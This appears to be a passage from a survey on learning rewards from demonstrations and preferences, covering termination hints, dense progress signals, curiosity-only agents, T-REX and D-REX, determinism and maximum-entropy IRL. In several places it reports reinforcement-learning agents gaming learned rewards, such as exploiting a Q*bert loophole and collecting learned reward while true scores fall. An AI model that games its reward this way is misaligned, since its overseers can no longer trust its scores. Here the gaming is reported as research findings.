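Researchers can remove this hint by running every episode for the same number of steps. A robot that falls over then stays on the ground until time runs out, so the learned reward has to favor standing up over lying there. A constant reward then gives every policy the same return, so the robot can't learn anything from it. Christiano and colleagues made this change to their robot tasks in 2017. The seals environments include standard robot tasks with the same change, and also remove other hints, such as a visible score.

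GAIL can succeed under these conditions. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the software library of the same name, reports tests of GAIL on five seals tasks. On Hopper without early endings, GAIL scored 2,671, against 2,631 for the expert and −60 for random actions. It also came close to the expert on Walker and scored 2,126 on Ant, against the expert's 2,408. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that uses the neutral formula, matched the expert on Hopper but scored only 722 on Walker, against the expert's 2,673, and did little better than random on Ant. So endings can inflate GAIL's scores, but they are not the only reason it works on these robots.

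Fixed episode lengths slow training because the agent spends many steps in situations it can no longer recover from, and sometimes they also make it perform much worse. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000-step episodes for robot tasks but kept the natural endings in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because fixing the length "significantly degraded performance".

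Hiding the boundaries between episodes altogether creates a separate problem. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this on Catch, a small game with a paddle and a ball. Hiding the termination signal from A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, cut its score from 0.996 to 0.0007, even though the game still reset as before. The agent was training on the true reward, so reward learning did not cause this failure. A substitute signal every 29 steps brought the score back to 0.992. A signal on a fixed schedule does not depend on how well the agent is doing, so researchers can use one to show the agent where episodes end without revealing what counts as success.

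### Neutral rewards

A neutral reward, which can be positive or negative, requires no change to the environment. Jena and colleagues show why it might help. Suppose an expert-like step earns *R* and any other step earns −*R*. Each detour then lowers the total reward, and going back and forth earns less than the expert's path at every discount factor. Ending the episode early with a wrong move also earns less. The neutral reward did best or tied for best on all five gridworlds, but each figure comes from only 60 test episodes across three training runs, so the difference between 97% and 93% on GoToDoor is about two episodes.

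The argument also depends on the classifier already being reliable. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most of the agent's steps earn negative rewards. The agent may then learn to end the episode before it learns to imitate the expert.

Chirra and colleagues seem to have seen this happen. On the fixed-length robot tasks, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL, but on MinAtar it did poorly, as did GAIL with the always-negative reward. They suggest that mostly negative rewards led the agents to end their games early, which in MinAtar means losing. That incentive would also explain why the same formula worked so well in the gridworlds, where at least some endings are successes and an early push towards the exit can help.

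They also used a language model to search for a better reward formula, testing candidates on one MinAtar game. The best formula gives rewards between 0 and 1, so it never penalises survival. It also beat GAIL, whose reward is never negative either, so the sign of the reward cannot fully explain its success. But staying alive is useful in the game used for the search, and the result may partly reflect that.

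### Recent practice

Researchers still use variable-length episodes in 2025 and 2026, with differing precautions. Gymnasium ends Hopper's episodes on a fall by default, though users can switch this off. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) covers robot-arm tasks that end on success, where positive rewards can keep an agent from finishing. It describes a fix that subtracts the highest possible reward from every step, which keeps the learned reward negative. This works because the designer already knows that finishing is good, and the termination signal makes that one fact very useful.

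The way an episode ends can reveal much more than one bit of information about the goal. In *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), simulated animals learn to reproduce recorded movements. To save training time, an episode ends when the body's position, orientation or joint angles stray too far from the recording. Even an agent given a constant positive reward would have to follow the recording to keep collecting it, so this setup would be a very weak test of a learned reward.

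### Real tasks also end on failure

Variable-length episodes can be realistic, since a drone that hits a wall stops flying. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) openly relies on such endings in navigation and locomotion tasks, where the agent has a separate goal to reach and termination only indicates failure. The imitation maintainers accept variable lengths in a similar case, where the termination condition is trivial and the task is complex. For example, a robot hand learns little about solving a Rubik's cube from episodes that end when it falls over. The maintainers ask researchers to disclose prominently that the endings hint at the goal.

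This defence is weaker for the standard benchmarks. Hopper's episode ends when the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, or drops below a set height. A real robot might lean that far and recover. The threshold is a designer's judgement about good posture, which is a large part of the task in Hopper.

Human supervision is a more realistic source of endings, since people stop robots that misbehave. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied this with simulated supervisors whose only control was an emergency stop. If the supervisor stops the agent whenever it takes any action but the best one, the agent can learn the task just by avoiding stops. Most supervisors are less strict. When one stopped a lunar lander only for descending too fast near the ground, an agent that had learned only to avoid stops stayed away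 from the ground altogether. In another test, such an agent succeeded 62% of the time when the stops were immediate and 1% when they came 32 steps late. An agent that also stayed close to an earlier policy succeeded 99% of the time in both cases.

Pronovost and colleagues also found that the way the software records a supervisor's stop matters. They fine-tuned an existing landing policy with an added reward of zero, which should have left it unchanged. But because each stop counted as a true ending, with nothing of value after it, the agent learned to avoid being stopped and its success rate collapsed. They now record a stop as a truncation, which ends the episode but still has the algorithm estimate the value of the next state. The agent then loses only the penalty the researchers chose for a stop.

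## Dense progress signals

A simulated robot whose episodes all last 1,000 steps can't learn anything from how they end, but in the standard tasks it still earns reward at every step for moving forward. This is a dense progress signal: frequent evidence, in the score or the observations, that the agent is getting closer to its goal. The term covers three properties that often occur together but help in different ways:

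- Frequent reward: the true reward arrives every few steps.
- Visible progress: the observations change steadily in one direction as the task advances, like a wall of bricks that gets emptier.
- Rewarding exploration: an agent that looks for new situations also scores well, because the new situations lie on the way to winning.

Frequent reward makes comparisons informative. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, a clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Suppose a game gives points once every 1,000 steps. About 2.5% of clips then contain points, and exactly one clip contains points in 4.9% of random pairs (2 × 0.025 × 0.975). Of 6,800 comparisons, about 330 would have a winner. In nearly all the rest, neither clip contains points, so the synthetic labeller labels the pair as indifferent. An indifferent label pushes the predicted preference towards 50%, and its loss can't fall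 below ln 2, about 0.69. The reward network learns to value the two clips equally, but not what would have been better. If half of all clips contained points, at least half of the pairs would have a winner.

Visible progress makes a crude learned reward good enough. Suppose an agent has to climb a ten-rung ladder and the true reward comes only at the top. The learned reward at each step might be the rung's number, its square or its square root. All three are wrong on nine of the ten rungs, yet under each the best policy is to climb as fast as possible and stay at the top. Even a reward that only tracks elapsed time can rank clips correctly if agents usually get further the longer they play.

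Rewarding exploration affects which clips are available to label, and a labeller can't prefer good behaviour until the agent has produced some. If the agent learns most of the task from the exploration reward alone, it has much less to learn from the labels.

### Playing without any reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the true reward. Each agent's only reward was its squared error in predicting the next frame from the current frame and its own action, so it sought out situations it could not yet predict. They also withheld the signal that an episode had ended, because a constant reward for staying alive is enough to score well in some games.

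The agents predicted a short list of features that a neural network computed from each frame, rather than raw pixels, which worked badly. In one version, the researchers trained this network to predict which action had led from one frame to the next, so that the features would describe what the agent controls. These agents collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In another version, the network kept its random starting weights, and the agents beat random play in 70% of the games. For most of the training period, the figures were about 71% and 67%.

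In Breakout, each brick that the ball hits disappears and gives points. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. When the agent runs out of lives, the full wall returns. The agent has seen that wall many times and finds it predictable, so it learns to avoid dying. It learned this even without the termination signal, because the reset was visible on the screen. Preference-learning experiments that hide the signal but show the game restarting leave the same hint.

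Burda and colleagues suggest that many popular testbeds may not need an external reward. They attribute this to game designers' skill at arranging challenges that guide the player through the game, so that novelty and score are correlated. Training without an external reward got Super Mario through 11 levels when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel.

But beating random actions is a low bar, and the study's main figures don't show how many games the agents played well. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. In Pong, the episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces rather than trying to win. A curious four-legged Ant learned something like walking, but it had no information about which way the track ran. In these cases, exploring teaches an agent how to control the environment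 but not what goal to pursue.

### Stronger explorers and harder games

Later methods got further in games that had seemed to need a reward. In *BYOL-Explore*, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to predict its own learned summary of future frames and tested it on ten Atari games known for being hard to explore. The table gives the highest score each agent reached at any point in training on curiosity alone. Random network distillation (RND), an older method, rewards an agent for reaching frames on which one network can't yet predict the output of a second, random network.

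| Game | BYOL-Explore | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 10,965 | 1,442 | 7,128 |
| Freeway | 13 | 10 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 796 | 955 | 3,351 |
| Hero | 22,079 | 16,964 | 30,826 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,147 | 2,306 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 1,499 | −84 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 5,496 | 4,309 | 69,571 |
| Q*bert | 200,081 | 12,233 | 13,455 |
| Solaris | 4,298 | 2,897 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 101 | 400 | 1,188 |

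BYOL-Explore beat the average human in three games, while RND did so in none. These results use the highest score of the whole run, which makes both methods look better than they are. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues counted the rooms the agent visited in Montezuma's Revenge, which averaged more than 20. They also let the curiosity rewards stop when an episode ended, which Burda and colleagues had avoided. Because these rewards are never negative, this adds a bias toward survival.

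Other results are much weaker. *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores at the end of training. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, its curiosity-only agent reached about 4% on Alien, 23% on Kangaroo and 4% on Ms Pacman. Its version of RND scored 206 points on Alien, slightly below random play at 228, whereas Guo and colleagues report 1,442 for the same method. The difference presumably comes from the training algorithm and from Guo and colleagues reporting the maximum rather than the final score. Whether a game needs a reward therefore depends partly on how well the agent explores, so the result of this test for a given game may change with the algorithm.

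The link between exploring and winning is weaker outside games with a fixed route. Guo and colleagues also used eight three-dimensional tasks where the agent must handle particular objects in the right order to reach an apple. The objects and their positions change in every episode. The agent beat the average human on four tasks when the task's reward was added to its curiosity, but earned some reward on only two with curiosity alone.

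A curiosity reward, like a trivial reward, contains no information about what the user wants, so it is a useful addition to the trivial-reward control. Together, these controls can show that an agent can score well just by staying alive (with a constant reward) or by exploring (with a curiosity reward).

### Rewards from ranked demonstrations

Visible progress may also explain some impressive results in demonstration learning. Most methods aim to copy the demonstrator, so they rarely do better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to exceed poor demonstrations by learning what made some of them better than others. Their method is Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX:

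1. Rank a set of demonstrations from worst to best.
2. Cut short clips from them, and label each clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
3. Fit a reward to these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Train a policy on the learned reward.

Each clip takes the rank of the demonstration it comes from, so one clip in a pair is labeled better even when nothing happens in either. Many of these labels are wrong for the particular clips, but a few demonstrations yield thousands of labels. In Atari, the researchers took 12 recordings of an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent at successive stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network.

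Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for human rankings. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), first clones the demonstrator's behaviour. It then makes the cloned policy take a random action some fraction of the time, from 2% to 100% in Atari, and ranks the recordings with less noise higher. The method assumes only that the demonstrator beats random play and that more noise means worse performance, which the researchers confirmed on nine tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

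The table compares each method with the best demonstration it received. The two methods used different demonstrations, and each score comes from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration (T-REX) | T-REX | Best demonstration (D-REX) | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
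| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games, and also on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. The Q*bert scores are poor evidence of how good the learned rewards were. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX's learned reward matched the true one badly, but T-REX still found a repeatable trick that wasn't in the demonstrations.

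Exceeding a weak demonstrator also requires less accuracy than it may seem. Let J* be the best possible true return and J_D the demonstrations' average return. Brown and colleagues prove that the policy trained on the learned reward beats the demonstrations if

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε_max is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ measures how much the trained policy and the best policy differ in the situations they visit. At γ = 0.99, the last term is 200 times ε_max. If the learned reward is off by up to 0.1, the demonstrations must fall short of the best return by more than 20 + ε_Φ to meet the condition. A poor demonstrator meets it easily, but an expert may not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for success, and it shows why the size of the improvement depends on how bad the demonstrations were. In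 Seaquest, both methods beat their demonstrations with scores under 1,000, while the expert player in Ibarz and colleagues' study averaged 74,374.

### Are these rewards progress meters?

A progress meter is a reward that rises as the game advances, whether or not the agent is playing well. T-REX is likely to learn one because, in every Atari game except Enduro, the clip from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better than choosing clips at random, probably in part because it encourages rewards that increase with progress.

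A reward equal to the number of steps since the start of the game would predict every label correctly, except for pairs that start at the same step. The network doesn't receive a step counter, but the Breakout screen shows how many bricks are left. So predicting the labels well is no evidence that the network has learned what distinguishes good play from bad.

Good players often last longer and get further, so a reward that measured only progress would give higher totals to better playthroughs. T-REX's learned totals followed the true scores closely in five of the eight games, but that isn't enough to show that it learned more than a measure of progress.

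Pong is more informative because it is the game in which prolonging play differs most clearly from winning, and four methods with little in common all did badly at it. T-REX's learned reward favoured longer games without a clear winner, and the trained agent's average score was −2. D-REX did better than a reward of +1 per step in every game except Pong. The curious agents maximised bounces, and Christiano and colleagues saw endless rallies when they collected all their labels at the start.

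There is also evidence that the rewards contain information beyond progress. In Seaquest, D-REX's reward gave a large penalty just before a collision with an enemy. In the other games, it outperformed a reward of +1 per step, which rules out a pure survival bonus. A closer control would be to train a reward network only to recognise which of two clips came later in the same game, then train an agent on that reward. The reward would contain information about progress but not about which player was better.

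On the simulated robots, the distinction between progress and the true reward hardly matters, because the task is to move forward as fast as possible. T-REX did about as well on most of these tests when the researchers ranked recordings by when the agent made them during training instead of by score. Ranking by time required no judgement of quality, but it still gave T-REX information about the true reward because the recorded agent had improved by training on that reward.

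Frequent, visible progress may also help a method tolerate ranking errors. On Hopper, T-REX still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. In Atari, crowdworkers ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

### When progress is rare

Ibarz and colleagues included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained only on preferences made no progress, and in Hero more labels did not help. The agents rarely reached anything that scored, so most comparisons were ties.

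Demonstrations partly solved the problem by taking the agent to places worth comparing. The researchers first trained the policy to imitate an expert, then added automatic labels marking the expert's clips as preferred over the agent's early ones. The agent then scored about 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge (the expert averaged 33,220), 52,000 in Private Eye (72,415) and 35,000 in Hero (71,023). T-REX also failed to beat human demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge, although it beat them in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

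In Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore scored 5,147 without any information about the goal, more than the agent with demonstrations and thousands of labels. The two studies used different algorithms and reported scores differently, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that finding the rewards was a larger obstacle in this game than knowing what they were. In Private Eye, the agent with demonstrations and labels scored higher, with 52,000 against BYOL-Explore's 5,496.

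Rare rewards also make a learned reward more fragile. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong. Error rates of that size had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers also froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found ways to collect learned reward while their true scores fell sharply. One cause was learned reward that came slightly early or late, which can let an agent collect it repeatedly without finishing the behavior it was meant to reward.

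The Branching task of Freire and colleagues isolates the problem of finding the goal. A random agent finds the one rewarded sequence of ten two-way choices with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Comparing two episodes is informative only if exactly one succeeds, which happens in about 1 in 512 random pairs. In 1,000 comparisons, a labeller would see about two such pairs on average, with a 14% chance of seeing none.

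Now suppose the task also gave a point for every correct choice until the first mistake. The best policy would be the same, but two random episodes would tie only when they went wrong at the same point. The probability of a tie is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{4^{10}} + \frac{1}{1024^2} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

About 667 of the 1,000 comparisons would then have a winner, up from two. The labeller, algorithm and goal are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the progress signal.

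Training can make the search harder still. Freire and colleagues point out that the policy trains on the current learned reward, which is essentially random in states that nobody has judged. If the agent reaches an excellent new state, that state's predicted reward will probably be lower than that of a fairly good state the agent already knows. The agent needs to reach the new state several times before the learned reward changes much, but the policy learns to avoid it, so the labeller never gets enough clips to correct the mistake.

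The researchers tried three remedies: slowing the policy's training, taking a random action 10% of the time when recording clips, and adding a curiosity bonus for behaviour that was rare in earlier comparisons. All three improved results on Branching, though slower training helped only a little. The curiosity bonus did badly on two other tasks with many possible states, apparently because the agent explored too much.

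### Labellers who supply the progress themselves

Human labellers can notice progress that the true reward misses. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment on Enduro, people favoured attempts that came close to overtaking another car, which gave the agent a dense progress signal that the score lacked.

Enduro is an odd example of a sparse game because, according to Ibarz and colleagues, its points arrive continuously, in proportion to the car's speed. When two very similar clips differed by a point, the synthetic labeller preferred one of them. The reward network failed to predict many of these fine distinctions. It learned to recognise important events such as crashes instead, and the agent still played well.

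The two descriptions may apply to different stages of learning. In the T-REX experiments, an ordinary agent with access to the true score earned no points in Enduro for about 3,000 training updates. Because a beginner gets almost no feedback and a competent driver gets it all the time, the density of a progress signal depends on the agent's skill as well as on the game. Recordings from a trained agent can therefore make the signal look denser than it is for an agent that starts from scratch.

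Human guidance of this kind doesn't reliably help. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, probably because people rewarded useful intermediate steps. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritised hitting the ball, and the agent sometimes dropped it to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the approved movement without making progress.

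### Tasks that go backwards or stand still

Robotics researchers also build progress meters on purpose, by training a model to estimate from video how much of a task is complete. A simple way to label the training frames is by elapsed time, so that the first frame of a successful recording is 0, the last is 1, and the one halfway through is 0.5. This suits tasks that look more finished in each frame than in the one before, but the labels can be wrong when a robot has to undo a step or wait.

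Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, put a key inside and close it again. The drawer is closed for the first and last fifths of the recording and open in between. A model that sees one frame at a time, and can't see the key once the drawer is closed, will do best by predicting the average progress label for each appearance. Closed-drawer frames have labels from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1, which average 0.5. Open-drawer frames have labels from 0.2 to 0.8, which also average 0.5, so the model gives every frame the same reward.

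Waiting causes a similar problem. If a robot switches on a kettle and nothing visible changes until the water boils, the model gives every frame of the wait the same value, so the reward can't show whether the robot has waited long enough. The model may also mistake incidental movement of other objects in the recordings for progress. A similar confusion occurs in the platform game CoinRun between running right and reaching the coin, which normally coincide.

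A model that receives the whole video so far could solve the drawer problem, because the video shows the key going in. It would still need recordings of failures, such as a robot opening and closing the drawer without putting anything inside. If every recording shows a success, the model can learn that the second closing means the task is complete, and the robot can earn the full reward with an empty drawer.

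## Determinism

A recording of a robot putting a key in a drawer is most useful if the same movements would work again, which deterministic dynamics guarantee. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. The dynamics are deterministic if, for every state and action, this probability is 1 for one next state and 0 for the rest. In a stochastic environment, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

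Determinism is separate from having a fixed starting state or full observability. A card game that deals a shuffled deck and then follows fixed rules has deterministic dynamics, even though the start is random and the players can't see each other's cards. A robot with slipping wheels can start from the same mark every time, with perfect sensors, and still end up in different places.

Determinism makes reward learning easier in three ways:

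- An agent can memorise a successful sequence of actions and repeat it without looking.
- A demonstration shows exactly what its actions achieve, so an algorithm doesn't have to separate the expert's skill from luck.
- A good outcome is proof of a good decision, at least as far as the clip shows the consequences.

### Memorised action sequences

Almost all Atari games are deterministic in the emulator that researchers use, and they always start in the same state. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) shows how well an agent can score by relying on this. Its test algorithm, the Brute, builds a tree of every action sequence it has tried and the points each one earned. It repeats the best sequence so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It needs to try each sequence only once because the result never changes. Nothing the Brute learns from one screen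 helps it play a similar one.

The remedy is sticky actions, where at each frame the game has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one. A memorised plan that changes action 20 times then has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of running with exactly the intended timing. An agent that watches the screen can adjust, since the average delay is only a third of a frame. The table compares the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learning agent, after 50 million frames.

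| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five deterministic games, and in an earlier comparison it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's score never changed by more than 11%. Having the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start is a weaker remedy, because the game is still deterministic from then on and methods like the Brute still do well.

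*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turns sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lower scores in this framework too, but the Rainbow agent still beats DQN.

The Brute trained on the true score, but memorisation can also make a learned reward look better than it is. The reward only has to lead the agent to one good sequence of actions, and its errors about other behaviour go undetected. In Q\*bert, agents can exploit bugs with perfectly timed actions, and T-REX and D-REX earned most of their points there from repeatable tricks. Testing the T-REX and D-REX agents with sticky actions would show whether their tricks depended on exact timing.

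### Learning from a single demonstration

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent using one recording of about 15 minutes of play, which scored 71,500. They made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The agent began training just before the end of the recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched the score the recording earned from that point on, the starting point moved back a little, until the agent was playing the whole game. If a reward requires *N* exact actions, random search takes time exponential in *N*, but this method can learn them in time proportional to *N*².

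The agent scored 74,500. When Salimans and Chen tested it with sticky actions, its average fell to about 10,000, and with 1% random actions it fell to 8,400. Waiting for up to 30 steps at the start lowered its score only a little. The Brute's score also fell under perturbation, but this agent did respond to the screen, and its perturbed scores were still the best published at the time. Salimans and Chen informally observed that human players also lose points under such perturbations, but fewer.

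This agent had access to the game's true score, so its result is not evidence about learned rewards. It does show how much a single demonstration can help when the game can return to any recorded moment and the remaining recorded actions still work from there.

An agent can also succeed without using its observations in environments that are not deterministic. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved each joint of a simulated robot along a wave that ignored all sensor readings. With about a dozen adjustable numbers, this method did about as well on five MuJoCo tasks as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, though not as well as the stronger SAC. A real four-legged robot moved at 0.36 metres per second using the waves, against 0.04 using the policy SAC had learned in simulation. Random pushes in simulation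 made the waves perform worse. But the walking tasks are easy partly because a regular gait tolerates small disturbances, and adding a little noise would not remove that advantage.

### Experts who can choose their luck

Inverse reinforcement learning has to allow for experts who make mistakes. One common model assumes that the expert is more likely to choose better actions but could choose any action. The probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* is e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q(s,a) is the value of the action and V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

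In a deterministic environment without discounting, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus V of the next state. To get the probability of a whole trajectory τ, multiply the probabilities of its actions. The V of each new state then cancels against the −V in the next factor, which leaves

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{V(s_0)}}$$

where R(τ) is the trajectory's return and s₀ its starting state. This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It treats the expert as choosing among whole trajectories, which is correct when choosing the actions also settles what happens.

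In a stochastic environment, it might seem enough to multiply this formula by the probability of each transition. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows why this fails. The result is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(R(\tau) + \sum_t \ln T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

An outcome with probability ½ therefore carries a penalty of only ln 2, or about 0.69 units of return, however terrible the other outcome is. The model assumes that the expert can secure the better outcome by accepting this penalty.

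Freire and colleagues built a task called RiskyPath to test for this mistake. The agent can reach the goal safely through a midway state or take a shortcut, which leads to the goal or to a trap with equal probability. Each step at the goal is worth 1 and each step in the trap is worth −100, and the agent can't leave either. After the shortcut, each step is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−100) = −49.5 on average. But when the shortcut does lead to the goal, the agent gets there one step sooner than by the safe route.

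Suppose an episode covers five states, including the start, and the agent never waits at the midway state. The table shows the model's predictions when it has the true reward.

| Trajectory | Return | Chance after choosing that route | Weight in the model | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 3 | 1 | e³ ≈ 20.1 | 42% |
| Shortcut to the goal | 4 | ½ | ½e⁴ ≈ 27.3 | 58% |
| Shortcut to the trap | −400 | ½ | ½e⁻⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0 | 0% |

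No expert could reach the goal by the shortcut in 58% of episodes, because they would fall into the trap about as often and the shares would add up to more than 100%. The shortcut returns −198 on average, so a sensible expert always takes the safe route. In Freire and colleagues' tests, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning performed poorly on this task even with demonstrations from an optimal expert.

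Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart proposed in 2010, fixes the mistake by returning to the expert's individual choices. The two versions value an action differently:

$$Q_{\text{max-ent}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \ln \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$$

$$Q_{\text{causal}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The maximum-entropy formula values the shortcut at ln(½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴⁰⁰), or about 3.3, which is more than the safe route's 3. The causal formula takes the ordinary average of the shortcut's two equally likely outcomes, 4 and −400, which is −198. The causal version did well on RiskyPath.

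The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the environment's randomness, so maximising it gives a bonus for actions with uncertain results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this bonus could draw a policy towards the most random parts of the environment, and that maximising causal entropy removes it.

The older model is still in use. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents the exponential formula for whole trajectories and extends it to stochastic environments by including the dynamics. Several methods for large tasks also use the model, and key results about AIRL hold only in deterministic environments. But the theoretical flaw doesn't necessarily lead to risky behaviour. Freire and colleagues found that methods that evaluate each state and action separately, such as GAIL and AIRL, avoided the problem on RiskyPath.

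### Noise in the robot tasks

*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added random noise to MuJoCo tasks and gave the agent no information about it. The paper compared existing methods, including DAC, Kostrikov and colleagues' corrected version of GAIL, with a new method that learns a model of the transitions and uses it in the reward. The table gives each method's best score as a percentage of the expert's score under the same conditions.

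| Task | DAC, no noise, 1,000 demonstrations | DAC, noise, 1,000 | DAC, noise, 10 | New method, noise, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107 | 132 | 56 | 135 |
| Half-Cheetah | 75 | 94 | 1 | 57 |
| Walker | 103 | 108 | 3 | 81 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, DAC did at least as well relative to the expert with noise as without it. With noise and only ten demonstrations, it almost completely failed on two tasks. Its score on Hopper was 1,000, which a robot can get by standing upright in place. Noise makes scarce demonstrations a bigger problem because it can push the agent into situations they don't cover, where its errors compound. The figures without noise are all for 1,000 demonstrations, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from noise and how much from having less data.

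The percentages also don't show how much harder the tasks became. On Half-Cheetah, the expert's score fell from about 13,500 to between 1,100 and 1,600. The new method's advantage comes only partly from its reward. It also trains the policy on transitions that its model generates, and Zhan and colleagues found that both parts helped.

Noise can also make it harder to copy an expert who sees more than the learner does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies learners that must infer the situation from a history of imperfect observations. If the dynamics are deterministic, a longer history makes the expert's policy easier to copy. With random dynamics, some error may remain however long the history is, while reinforcement learning can keep improving. From tests on simulated walking tasks with motor noise, the paper concludes that reinforcement learning does better than copying on those tasks.

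### Lucky clips

Labellers who compare clips can also mistake luck for skill. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action and a gamble that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ruins the task. A labeller who judges clips by their outcomes will prefer the gamble in 60% of comparisons. If the reward network receives only the state and the action, it must give the gamble the same reward whether it succeeds or fails. The Bradley–Terry formula then sets that reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the reward for the safe action. The gap is the same whether failure loses 1 point or 1,000, so the agent learns to gamble. In a deterministic environment, the gamble would always turn out the same way and all the labels would agree.

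Letting the reward depend on the outcome helps, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) shows that it may not be enough. In its example, the safe action earns 0, while the gamble loses 10 half the time and wins the other half. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. A labeller who judges by outcomes and never errs prefers a win to safety and safety to a loss in both cases, so no number of these labels can show which action is better.

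The rate of labelling errors could in principle reveal the size of the win. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller would prefer safety to a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Telling these rates apart would take very many labels.

### Regret instead of reward

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge decisions as well as outcomes. Their model predicts preferences from regret, the amount of expected return that the actions in a clip σ give up:

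$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

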